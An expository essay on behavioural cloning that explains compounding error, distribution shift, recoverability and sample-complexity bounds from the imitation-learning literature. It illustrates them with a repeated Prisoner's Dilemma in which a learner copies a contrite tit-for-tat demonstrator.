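# Does copying a cooperative demonstrator carry over to new situations? Compounding error and distribution shift in behavioural cloning

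## What does it mean to teach cooperation by example?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from recordings of someone else acting. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopter flight and game-playing programs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it is appealing because, for many tasks, the desired behaviour is easy to demonstrate but hard to score with a formula.

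Cooperation seems easier to demonstrate than to specify. Most people could point to someone who treats others decently, but few could write a formula for doing so. One natural plan for making an AI system cooperative is therefore to record what a kind person, or a program that cooperates well, does and train the system to do the same. But the recordings will be finite, so the system will eventually meet a situation they don't cover.

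### Learning by copying

The person or program in the recordings is the *demonstrator*, or *expert*, though Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert's behaviour is the best possible. A *state* is everything the learner can see when it chooses an action. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or the probabilities of several actions. The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of successive decisions in one episode, such as a drive, a game or a conversation. A recording is a list of pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the demonstrator took in it.

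*Behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats this list as an ordinary prediction exercise. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the steps. The learner puts the pairs from all the recordings into one pool, ignoring which episode each came from, and adjusts its policy until the policy gives high probability to the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrator's states. With $M$ recorded pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ and a finite set of possible actions, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises the average loss

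$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} -\ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Each term is the penalty for one recorded choice. The penalty is zero if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 100%, about 0.01 if the probability was 99%, and very large if it was close to zero. The average covers only states that the demonstrator visited, so the policy's behaviour elsewhere does not affect the score. The formula also contains no term for the demonstrator's reasons or for the outcome. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, criticises imitation in general on the same grounds, saying that the model copies the expert's path without learning why the path was good or what to do when no example fits.

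*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains an already pretrained language model on example responses, is a form of behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token the demonstrator wrote. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. A chatbot that learned from transcripts of a patient and honest assistant can therefore, at least in principle, fail in the same ways as a cloned driver.

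### A cooperator in good company

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a *social dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) gave a language model the following payoffs, with the player's own points first and the partner's second.

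| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating. Repeating the game can make cooperation possible, because a player can respond to a defection in the next round.

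Rewarding a player for its own points does not guarantee that it will learn to cooperate. One of the partners that Tennant and colleagues used played *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. The model they trained against this partner, with its own points as the reward, learned to defect. So a designer who wants a cooperative player has some reason to look for a better way to train it than rewarding its score.

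The demonstrator here will be a variant of tit-for-tat. Plain tit-for-tat has a well-known weakness: a single accidental defection between two such players starts a long run of retaliation. *Contrite tit-for-tat*, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, fixes this by tracking whether each player is in good standing. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund give the exact rules in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. A player is in good standing after cooperating or after a provoked defection, meaning one made while in good standing against a partner who is not. Any other defection puts the player in bad standing. Contrite tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and defects only when provoked.

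Suppose two such players have been cooperating and one defects by mistake in round 4. That player gets 4 points and falls into bad standing, while the partner gets 0. In round 5 the partner retaliates but stays in good standing because its defection was provoked. The player who slipped cooperates anyway and gets 0, and by cooperating it restores its good standing. In round 6 both cooperate again. Each has earned 4 points over rounds 4 and 5, instead of the 6 they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

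A player can't follow this strategy by looking only at the last round's moves. Suppose I cooperated and my partner defected. I should retaliate if the defection was unprovoked, but cooperate if my partner was punishing my earlier slip. The state in this example therefore has to be the whole history of the match.

Each recorded match lasts ten rounds, the demonstrator's partners also cooperate, and no one ever makes a mistake. Every recorded round therefore shows two players cooperating after a history of nothing but cooperation. A ten-round match can pass through 349,525 different histories, counting the empty one at the start, and the recordings contain only ten of them. The recordings include no retaliation or contrition, and they would look exactly the same if the demonstrator were a player who always cooperates, whatever has happened in earlier rounds.

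There is nothing far-fetched about such a data set. Anyone who records a considerate person among considerate friends will collect something like it.

### Two ways of leaving the recordings

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the states seen in training and those encountered in use. The learner's own actions or a change in the world can cause it, and much confusion about imitation comes from not distinguishing these two causes.

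*Learner-caused shift* happens when the learner's own actions lead it to states the demonstrator never visited. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns from a human how to stop at a yellow light. In the human's driving, the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. A learner that relies on this pattern does well on the recordings. On the road, it brakes once by mistake, takes its own braking as a cue to brake, and keeps braking. The shift comes from the change of driver, since the road and traffic lights are the same as before.

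Suppose a learner in the game has copied the demonstrator and cooperates with probability 99% in each of the ten recorded states. It cooperates in every round of about 90% of matches. In the other 10% or so, it defects against a partner who did nothing wrong and, if any rounds remain, has to continue from a history that no recording contains.

*World-caused shift* arises because the task, the partner or the stakes differ from those demonstrated. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, mention a crash-prediction system that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. This shift would have happened with or without the learner. The equivalent in the game is a new partner who defects in round 1, or a change in the payoffs that makes betrayal worth 40 points instead of 4. The partner is part of the learner's world, so a change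 of partner counts as world-caused shift even if the rules stay the same.

An unfamiliar state comes from the new situation if the demonstrator would also have reached it in the learner's place, and from the learner's own errors if not. The demonstrator would also have suffered the new partner's defection in round 1, so that state comes from the new situation. But the demonstrator never defects unprovoked, so a state that follows an unprovoked defection by the learner comes from the learner's error. In practice, the two causes soon mix: an unfamiliar partner defects, the learner responds badly, the partner responds to that, and within a few rounds the history is a result of both.

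More accurate copying helps with only one of these problems. If the learner cooperated with certainty in all ten recorded states and played only the old partners, it would never leave the recorded states. But even a perfect copy would not help against a partner who opens with a defection, because the recordings contain no reply to a defection. A million more matches with the old partners would only add more rounds of mutual cooperation. More generally, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that if the states the expert meets in the new environment do not overlap with those it met in the old one, even infinite data from the old environment cannot determine what the expert would do.

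The best-known worry in the literature is *compounding error*, in which one mistake makes later ones more likely or more serious, so that in the worst case total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. That argument is about learner-caused shift, and it assumes that the world works the same way in use as in training. When people ask whether a kind AI system will stay kind in "new situations", they usually mean world-caused shift, such as strangers, temptations or higher stakes. Neither a theorem that rules out compounding error nor a long, uneventful run with familiar partners would answer their question.

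The usual terms do not help much. Spencer and colleagues call the learner-caused kind "feedback-driven covariate shift", while Krueger and colleagues use a broader term, "auto-induced distributional shift", for any case where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "distributional shift" for cases where some component of the interaction changes, such as how the environment responds to actions. When a learned policy reaches states that its data cover poorly in an unchanged environment, they regard that as a problem of data coverage.

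The standard check on a trained model can miss both kinds of shift. Developers usually hold back some of the recordings and test the policy's predictions on them, but those states come from the demonstrator too. In the game, they would all show mutual cooperation, so a learner that had not learned how to respond to defection could still get a perfect score. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, recommends adding trials in which the policy carries out the whole task itself. These trials can expose the learner's own drift, but they will reveal problems with new partners only if they include new partners.

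### Doing the same, or doing as well

When the learner reaches states outside the recordings, its cooperation might be said to transfer if it *does what the demonstrator would have done* in those states, or if it *achieves what the demonstrator would have achieved* in its place. Theorists have used both standards. Foster and colleagues measure the gap between the learner's expected reward and the expert's, using a reward that the learner never observes. Spencer and colleagues allow the cost to be either the task's own or a count of disagreements with the expert, and note that their analysis is the same in both cases.

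The mathematics may be the same for both standards, but the same learner can score quite differently under each. The table below shows three ten-round matches. "Always cooperates" is a learner that drew the simplest lesson from the recordings. The unforgiving partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the match.

| Partner | Learner | Rounds in which the learner acts as the demonstrator would | Learner's points | Demonstrator's points in its place |
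|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Always cooperates | 1 of 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat, slips once in round 4 | Always cooperates | 9 of 10 | 27 | 28 |
| Unforgiving | Contrite tit-for-tat, slips once in round 1 | 9 of 10 | 11 | 30 |

Against the constant defector, the learner fails on both counts. In each of the other two matches, it departs from the demonstrator's behaviour in exactly one round. In one match, it doesn't punish a partner's slip and finishes one point behind. In the other, it defects in the first round against a partner who never forgives, then behaves as a contrite player should for the remaining nine rounds. It ends with 11 points, where the demonstrator would have had 30. A learner that agrees with the demonstrator in 90 per cent of rounds can therefore get a near-perfect result or a very poor one, depending on which round differs and who the partner is.

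"Achieving as much" also depends on whose points you count. If the designer cares about the two players' total, the learner that always cooperates does better than the demonstrator in both matches. Its total is 58 against the demonstrator's 56 with the partner who slipped, and 40 against 22 with the constant defector, though all 40 points go to the defector. Whether that is admirable generosity or a failure to learn to protect its own score depends on what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and ten rounds of mutual cooperation are consistent with either aim.

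## Why can a small copying error grow into a large one?

The learner that slipped in round 1 against the unforgiving partner finished its ten-round match 19 points behind the demonstrator. In a match of a hundred rounds, the same slip would have spoiled the next ninety-nine. A longer match gives the learner more chances to slip and leaves more rounds for each slip to spoil. These two effects multiply, so the total loss can grow with the square of the match's length.

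Builders of self-driving vehicles met this problem early. Spencer and colleagues credit Dean Pomerleau with first observing it in imitation learning. In *ALVINN*, his 1988 paper on a neural network that steered a converted van, Pomerleau warned that the network needs examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. A good driver rarely provides examples of recovery, because the van is rarely in the wrong place.

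A program can predict a demonstrator's actions well on held-back recordings and still fail when it acts on its own. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a racing game from a human player's screen images and steering angles. Its errors on held-back recordings were close to its errors on the training recordings, so it had not just memorised its examples. It still left the track three or four times a lap, and training on more recordings did not fix this. Each small steering error took the car closer to the edge, where the images were less like those in the training recordings and another error was more likely.

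### Counting the cost of a first mistake

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1 and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate on the expert's states: the probability, averaged over the $T$ steps, that it picks a different action from the expert's. If $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

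$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2.$$

Until its first mistake, the learner has done everything the expert would have done, so it is still in states that the expert visits, and the error rate from the recordings still applies. If $\epsilon_t$ is that error rate at step $t$, the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$.

After the first mistake, nothing in the training constrains the learner, so the proof assumes the worst. It charges the full cost of 1 for the mistaken step and for every step after it, which makes $T-t+1$ steps in all. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives

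$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; \epsilon T^2.$$

The final equality holds because the $\epsilon_t$ average $\epsilon$, so they sum to $\epsilon T$. If the error rate is the same at every step, the middle sum is $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the bound. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), gives $\epsilon T(T-1)/2$ because it counts only the steps after the mistake.

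Suppose a program labels $T$ unrelated photographs and gets each one wrong with probability $\epsilon$. A wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next, so the program makes $\epsilon T$ mistakes on average. That average only doubles when $T$ doubles, whereas a cloned driver's loss can quadruple over twice the horizon.

The quadratic growth has to stop, because the learner can lose at most 1 unit of reward per step, or $T$ over $T$ steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore gives the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $\epsilon T^2$, up to a constant factor. With an error rate $\epsilon$ of 1%, the two are equal at 100 steps. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer rules out the learner losing all the reward.

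The proof also assumes that each action is either right or wrong. A cloned steering angle is nearly always slightly off. For continuous actions like this, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with the horizon in some problems.

### A problem with three states

This worst-case bound is not overly pessimistic, at least when we know only the learner's error rate. Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, shows why with a three-state problem.

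Every episode begins in a start state. The expert's first action leads to a good state, which gives 1 point per step. The expert stays there and earns $T-1$ points in total. The other first action leads to a bad state, which gives no points. The learner takes the wrong first action with probability $\epsilon T$. It behaves perfectly in the good state, but in the bad state it always picks an action that keeps it there.

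On the expert's states, this learner can err at only one of the $T$ steps, with probability $\epsilon T$, so its average error rate is $\epsilon$. Its wrong choice in the bad state isn't included in this rate because the expert never goes there. But with probability $\epsilon T$ the learner loses all $T-1$ points, so its expected loss is $\epsilon T(T-1)$. With a horizon of 100 and an error rate of 0.1%, it takes the wrong first step in 10% of episodes and loses an average of 9.9 points per episode. A hundred independent predictions at the same error rate would contain 0.1 mistakes on average.

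Janson's learner loses about twice as much as one whose errors are spread evenly, because it makes all its errors at the first step, when an error can affect the whole episode. The example in Ross and Bagnell's paper has the same form. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports that the learner in that example incurs the maximum cost throughout the episode with probability $\epsilon T$ and otherwise does as well as the expert.

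Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which no single mistake is fatal. A learner practises predicting the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has to work from its own previous answer. Its expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac{1}{2}.$$

In a sequence with two possible items, one error can make every later answer wrong until another error happens to correct it. With an error rate of 1%, a sequence of 100 would then contain about 29 mistakes on average, compared with one if the predictions were independent.

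These examples show how much harm a given error rate can do, but not that a learner with good data would have that error rate. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that a learner can achieve zero loss in Ross and Bagnell's example from a single full demonstration. The theorem assumes an error rate $\epsilon$ and does not establish how quickly more recordings would reduce it.

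### One slip in a long match

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma behaves much like the three-state problem if the partner never forgives. Suppose that the learner cooperates with probability 99% in each round, as before, and that its first defection ends mutual cooperation for good. The probability that the first $t$ rounds all go well is $(1-\epsilon)^t$. Adding these probabilities over all $T$ rounds gives the expected number of rounds before the first slip, and subtracting that from $T$ gives the expected number from the first slip on:

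$$T-\frac{(1-\epsilon)\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^T\right)}{\epsilon}.$$

The table compares this number with the number of slips to expect if each affected only its own round, and with the bound.

| Rounds in the match | Slips, if each affected only its own round | Rounds from the first slip on | Bound (smaller of $T$ and $\epsilon T^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
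| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 |

Lengthening a match from 10 rounds to 100 multiplies the damage by about 70, not far short of the factor of 100 that purely quadratic growth would produce. Going from 100 rounds to 1,000 multiplies it by only 24, because there is little cooperation left to lose. In the longest match, a learner that copies correctly 99% of the time spends nine tenths of the rounds after its own error has ended cooperation.

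Few partners are this harsh. If the partner instead plays plain tit-for-tat and never slips, what happens after the learner's slip depends on what the learner does next.

A contrite learner accepts its punishment, and both players are cooperating again after two rounds. In each of those rounds, they earn 4 points between them instead of 6, so they lose 4 points in total because of the slip.

Suppose the learner also plays plain tit-for-tat. In the round after its slip, it cooperates because the partner has just cooperated, while the partner defects because the learner has just defected. They swap roles every round after that. Their joint score in each of these rounds is 2 points lower than under mutual cooperation. Another slip may restore mutual cooperation, but it may just as easily lead to mutual defection, which lowers the joint score by 4 points a round.

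The next table gives the average joint loss when the learner slips in 1% of rounds, whatever has happened before.

| Rounds in the match | Joint points with unbroken cooperation | Lost by a contrite learner and its partner | Lost by a tit-for-tat learner and its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 600 | 4 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 40 | 1,803 |

The contrite learner's loss grows in proportion to the length of the match. The tit-for-tat learner's loss grows in almost the same way as the losses of learners paired with the unforgiving partner, even though its own partner will cooperate again after a single friendly move.

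Both learners give cooperation a probability of 99% in every recorded state, so they get the same score on the recordings and on held-back matches. A learner that tries to cooperate every time also gets this score. Against a tit-for-tat partner, it would do exactly as well as the contrite learner, because a player who never means to retaliate also accepts punishment. The training method and chance determine which of these habits a learner ends up with.

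*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that contrition restores cooperation especially quickly when the other players have adapted to random errors. In *The logic of contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) found that it copes well with errors in carrying out a move but is vulnerable to errors in perceiving one, because a player who misreads a cooperative move as a defection does not know there is anything to be contrite about.

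### How much one wrong action costs

A mistake can cause further harm because the partner will not resume cooperating or because the learner does not know how to restore cooperation. Theorists separate these causes by asking what would happen if the expert took over immediately after the mistake.

Let $Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $t$ to the end if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert makes every choice after that. *Recoverability* depends on the largest drop in this reward that one wrong action can cause:

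$$u=\max_{t,\,s,\,a}\left[\,Q_t^{\pi^*}\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big)-Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a)\right].$$

The maximum covers every state the learner might reach. A small $u$ means mistakes are easy to recover from. Duisterhof and colleagues compare walking across a flat field with walking along a mountain ridge. The walker may misstep equally often on both, but on the ridge a single misstep can be fatal, and even an expert who took over halfway down the cliff could not recover.

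In the game, the reward is the two players' joint points and the expert is contrite tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat partner, $u$ is 4 points, whether the match lasts ten rounds or a thousand. Against the unforgiving partner, a slip in round 1 loses the pair $4T-6$ points even if the demonstrator plays every later round, which is 34 points in a match of 10 rounds and 394 in a match of 100. Even a skilled learner cannot reduce this loss, because the partner does not respond to amends.

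Recoverability also depends on the expert. If the demonstrator played plain tit-for-tat, its taking over after a slip would only continue the retaliation, so it couldn't show the learner how to restore cooperation, and $u$ would be $2T$ even with a forgiving partner.

The size of $u$ also depends on how cost is measured. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, Ross and colleagues note that $u$ is at most 1, since the expert never disagrees with itself after taking over. By that measure, a slip against the unforgiving partner is trivial, even though it loses a lot of points.

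Ross and colleagues use $u$ to prove a second bound, $J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$. Suppose the learner plays the first few steps and the expert plays the rest. Letting the learner play one more step before the expert takes over adds loss only if the learner chooses differently from the expert in that step, and then it adds at most $u$. Repeating this until the learner plays the whole episode adds at most $uT\epsilon$. If $u$ does not grow with the horizon, the average loss per step does not grow either.

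In this bound, $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that *the learner* reaches. Behavioural cloning keeps the error rate low only in the states that the expert reaches, and the two rates can differ greatly. In a 100-round match with a tit-for-tat partner, $u$ is 4 for both learners, since they face the same partner and copy the same expert. The contrite learner departs from what the expert would do in 1% of rounds, so it loses $4\times100\times0.01=4$ points. The tit-for-tat learner departs from it in 18.8% of rounds, because it keeps retaliating when the expert would cooperate. It therefore loses $4\times100\times0.188\approx75$ points. It slips no more often than the contrite learner, and its extra loss comes entirely from states that the recordings do not contain.

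The proof of the quadratic bound counts the loss from a wrong action and from the learner's own play afterwards, however bad that play is. An expert's ability to recover in two rounds therefore doesn't change the bound if the learner has never seen a recovery. Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep causing trouble, rather than as the number of decisions. For the contrite learner with the tit-for-tat partner, the effective horizon is two rounds, even in a match of a thousand.

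### Putting recovery into the recordings

A designer may be unable to control a partner's temper but can often control what the recordings contain. Spencer and colleagues add a quantity $C$ to the analysis, the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the demonstrator does. They show that a cloned policy's extra cost is at most the smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. If the demonstrator sometimes visits every state the learner will reach, $C$ is finite, and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to the horizon, provided that $C$ and $u$ do not grow with it. If the learner reaches even one state that the demonstrator never visits, $C$ is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies.

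The ten recorded rounds of mutual cooperation are the infinite case, since they include no history with a slip in it. A demonstrator that occasionally defected by accident, was punished and then cooperated again would have been more useful, because the learner could have copied its recovery after slips of its own. The slips would have to appear only as part of the history, with training on the moves that followed, or the learner would learn to slip as well.

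Pomerleau added examples of steering back on course without asking anyone to drive badly. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he described software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each altered image, the software calculated the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles an hour, including along stretches of road that were not in its training data.

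The method worked because simple geometry gives the right correction for a van that is a metre off centre. The correction is just as easy to work out in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a designer could write slips into the recorded histories and use the rules of contrition to fill in the replies. There is no such formula for a quarrel between friends, so the designer would have to ask the demonstrator what a considerate person would do next.

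## Do copying errors always compound?

A designer can't directly set the error rate in the quadratic bound but can usually decide how many recordings to collect. The designer then needs to know how quickly the loss falls with more recordings, and whether longer episodes need more of them. Theorists have given answers that look contradictory at first.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues analyse the simplest case in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, with $|S|$ possible states and a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. The learner has $n$ recorded episodes. It copies the recorded action wherever it has one and acts arbitrarily elsewhere, so it errs only in states missing from the recordings. A state that the expert visits with probability $p$ at a given step is missing from all $n$ recordings with probability $(1-p)^n$,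 so it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected error rate at that step. This is never more than $0.37/n$, because the states likely to be missing are those the expert rarely visits. Summing over all states gives an error rate of order $|S|/n$, which the quadratic bound turns into a loss of order $|S|T^2/n$.

They also proved that no method can do better in general. In a state missing from the demonstrations, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where any action would lead, and a wrong guess can hurt its performance for the rest of the episode. The limit applies even if the learner acts for $n$ episodes itself and asks the expert what to do in every state it reaches. But knowing in advance how the environment responds to each action reduces the loss to order $|S|T^{3/2}/n$.

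This result allows the expert to follow a different rule at every step, so it doesn't prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general. Under that assumption, the learner can't use what the expert did in a state at step 3 to predict what it would do in the same state at step 4. A longer episode therefore gives the learner more to learn as well as more time to suffer from a mistake. Few real demonstrators change their rule at every step, and a considerate person, for example, stays considerate throughout a conversation.

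### One policy for every step

Foster and colleagues worked out what happens when the learner can use one policy throughout the episode, as nearly all practical systems do. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner chooses from, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in it, and $R$ the largest total reward an episode can give. The learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest logarithmic loss, the penalty of $-\ln \pi(a\mid s)$ for each recorded choice that behavioural cloning normally uses. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

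$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ now stands for expected reward instead of cost. The horizon does not appear. If each step can earn one point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, but not with its square.

The proof looks at whole episodes instead of single steps. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the environment's responses. Since the responses don't depend on which policy the learner picks, minimising the summed logarithmic loss amounts to finding the policy that makes the recorded episodes most likely. Statisticians have long known how well this method works. They measure the result by the squared Hellinger distance between two probability distributions, here distributions over possible episodes $\tau$:

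$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 2 if they have no episode in common. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over episodes is at most $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, however long the episodes are.

This distance limits the lost reward because it bounds the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. The learner's mistakes lead to unfamiliar states, but only after the first disagreement. Until then, both see the same states, as in the proof of the quadratic bound, so the probability is the same whichever of them acts. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate it. Foster and colleagues show that this probability is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, and a disagreement can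 reduce the reward by at most $R$.

A single mistake can still ruin a whole episode in this analysis. The improvement comes from counting mistakes per episode instead of per step. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps could mean one mistake in every episode, or 100 mistakes in one episode out of 100. The quadratic bound has to allow for the first possibility, in which every episode goes wrong. Foster and colleagues' bound limits the share of episodes that contain any mistake.

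In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the extra factor of $T$ can come back if the learner may use a different rule in each round. Suppose it considers only rules that depend on whether each player is in good standing. There are four combinations of standing and two possible actions in each, which makes 16 rules, including contrite tit-for-tat. With a separate choice of rule in each round, the learner has $16^T$ policies, so $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$. The table gives the number of recorded matches needed for the bound to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learner loses no more than a tenth of $R$.

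| Rounds in the match | One rule for all rounds | A separate rule for each round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 520 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 520 | 22,500 |
| 1,000 | 520 | 222,000 |

With separate rules, the loss in points again grows with the square of the horizon, which agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues. These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and the real requirement can be much lower. For example, if the partners always cooperate and never slip, every recorded match is the same, so a learner that fits one match perfectly has nothing left to learn about playing with those partners.

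### Asking the expert, and measuring the loss

Foster and colleagues prove that a learner with a shared policy can't do better by asking the expert questions during training, unless the problem has some further structure. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses an amount of order $T/n$, even though a single mistake loses at most one point if the expert acts from then on. Questions can fail to help when the only situation that separates the two candidates is rare. If it comes up in one episode out of $n$, the learner will often finish $n$ episodes without meeting it, and answers about other situations don't show which candidate is right.

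In some problems, an expert's first move is very hard to copy, but the right response to a poor first move is simple. A learner might need thousands of examples to learn how a tactful person opens a difficult conversation, but only a few to learn how that person apologises for opening it badly. A learner that can make its own mistakes and ask about them can learn the apology instead, whereas one with only recordings has to learn the opening. Asking questions also helps when each step has its own rule and mistakes are easy to recover from.

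Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training neural networks to copy other neural networks of the same design, so the learner was able to represent the expert. They used Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemy ships. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. The share of reward that the learner lost hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer episodes helped in BeamRider because each recording contained more examples.

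The result was different for text generation, where a small language model had to complete a string of brackets so that every open bracket was closed in the right order. With a fixed number of recordings, the model failed more often as the required completion got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert network, which had to become more complex to handle longer strings and so gave the learner more to copy. As evidence, they report that a measure of the size of the expert's weights grew with the horizon. The bound allows for this, since a more complex expert requires a larger $\Pi$. But it means that error is independent of the horizon only when longer episodes don't require a more complex expert, which may be true of ten more minutes of small talk but may not be true of ten more rounds of a negotiation.

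### Demonstrators who vary and demonstrators who slip

A deterministic expert makes the learner's job easy, because one contrary action is enough to rule out a wrong policy. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the learner has to estimate frequencies, and it takes many rounds to tell a player who cooperates 90% of the time from one who cooperates 85% of the time. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order

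$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+R\ln n\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its reward. It is zero for a deterministic expert and at most $R^2$. Halving the first term takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. If each step can earn one point, keeping the total loss below a fixed number of points can take a number of recordings proportional to $T^2$, even if the learner uses one policy for all steps and can question the expert. The number of recordings required falls back to order $T$ if no single action can change the expert's expected reward by more than a fixed amount.

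In all these results, the learner tries to do as well as the demonstrator, lapses included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, set a higher target. Their demonstrator follows a good policy but slips with probability $\eta$ at each step, doing something else instead, and the learner should match the good policy without the slips. They show that the number of recordings needed can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, even if the learner knows how often the demonstrator slips and what it does when it slips. With a slip rate of 1%, this factor is 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000 steps. Only about one in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 steps contains no slip, and in the worst case the part of a recording after a slip is of little use.

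If the learner can act for itself and ask the same fallible demonstrator about the states it reaches, the number of recordings it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small network that had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out its intermediate steps. The demonstrator had a 20% chance of error at each token and produced only noise after its first error. Behavioural cloning learned nothing from more than a million demonstrations, and the usual methods of querying the demonstrator also learned nothing. The method they derived from their theory reached perfect accuracy.

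Their result qualifies the advice to put slips into the recordings. After an accidental defection, a contrite player and its partner resume cooperating within two rounds, so most of the recording stays useful. Slips are riskier when they change everything that follows, as when a mediator loses their temper early in a long dispute.

### Experts the learner cannot represent

The favourable bounds assume *realizability*, meaning that $\Pi$ contains the expert. A learner that sees only the last round's moves does not meet this condition in the repeated game, because contrite tit-for-tat depends on who is in good standing. Recordings of unbroken cooperation would hide the problem, since "cooperate after mutual cooperation" fits them perfectly. If the recordings included slips, the learner could match how often the demonstrator retaliates, but it could not tell an unprovoked defection from a deserved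 punishment, however many matches it saw.

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's episodes and those of the closest policy in $\Pi$. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a learner that minimises logarithmic loss can end up with a policy whose squared distance is of order $T\varepsilon^2$, even with unlimited data. A compromise that is nearly harmless in a short exchange can therefore become a serious error in a long one. The same factor of $T$ affects every method that sums a separate loss for each step, including those that query the expert. The paper describes a way to avoid this factor in principle, but it also proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce it to a constant for a simplified model of text generation.

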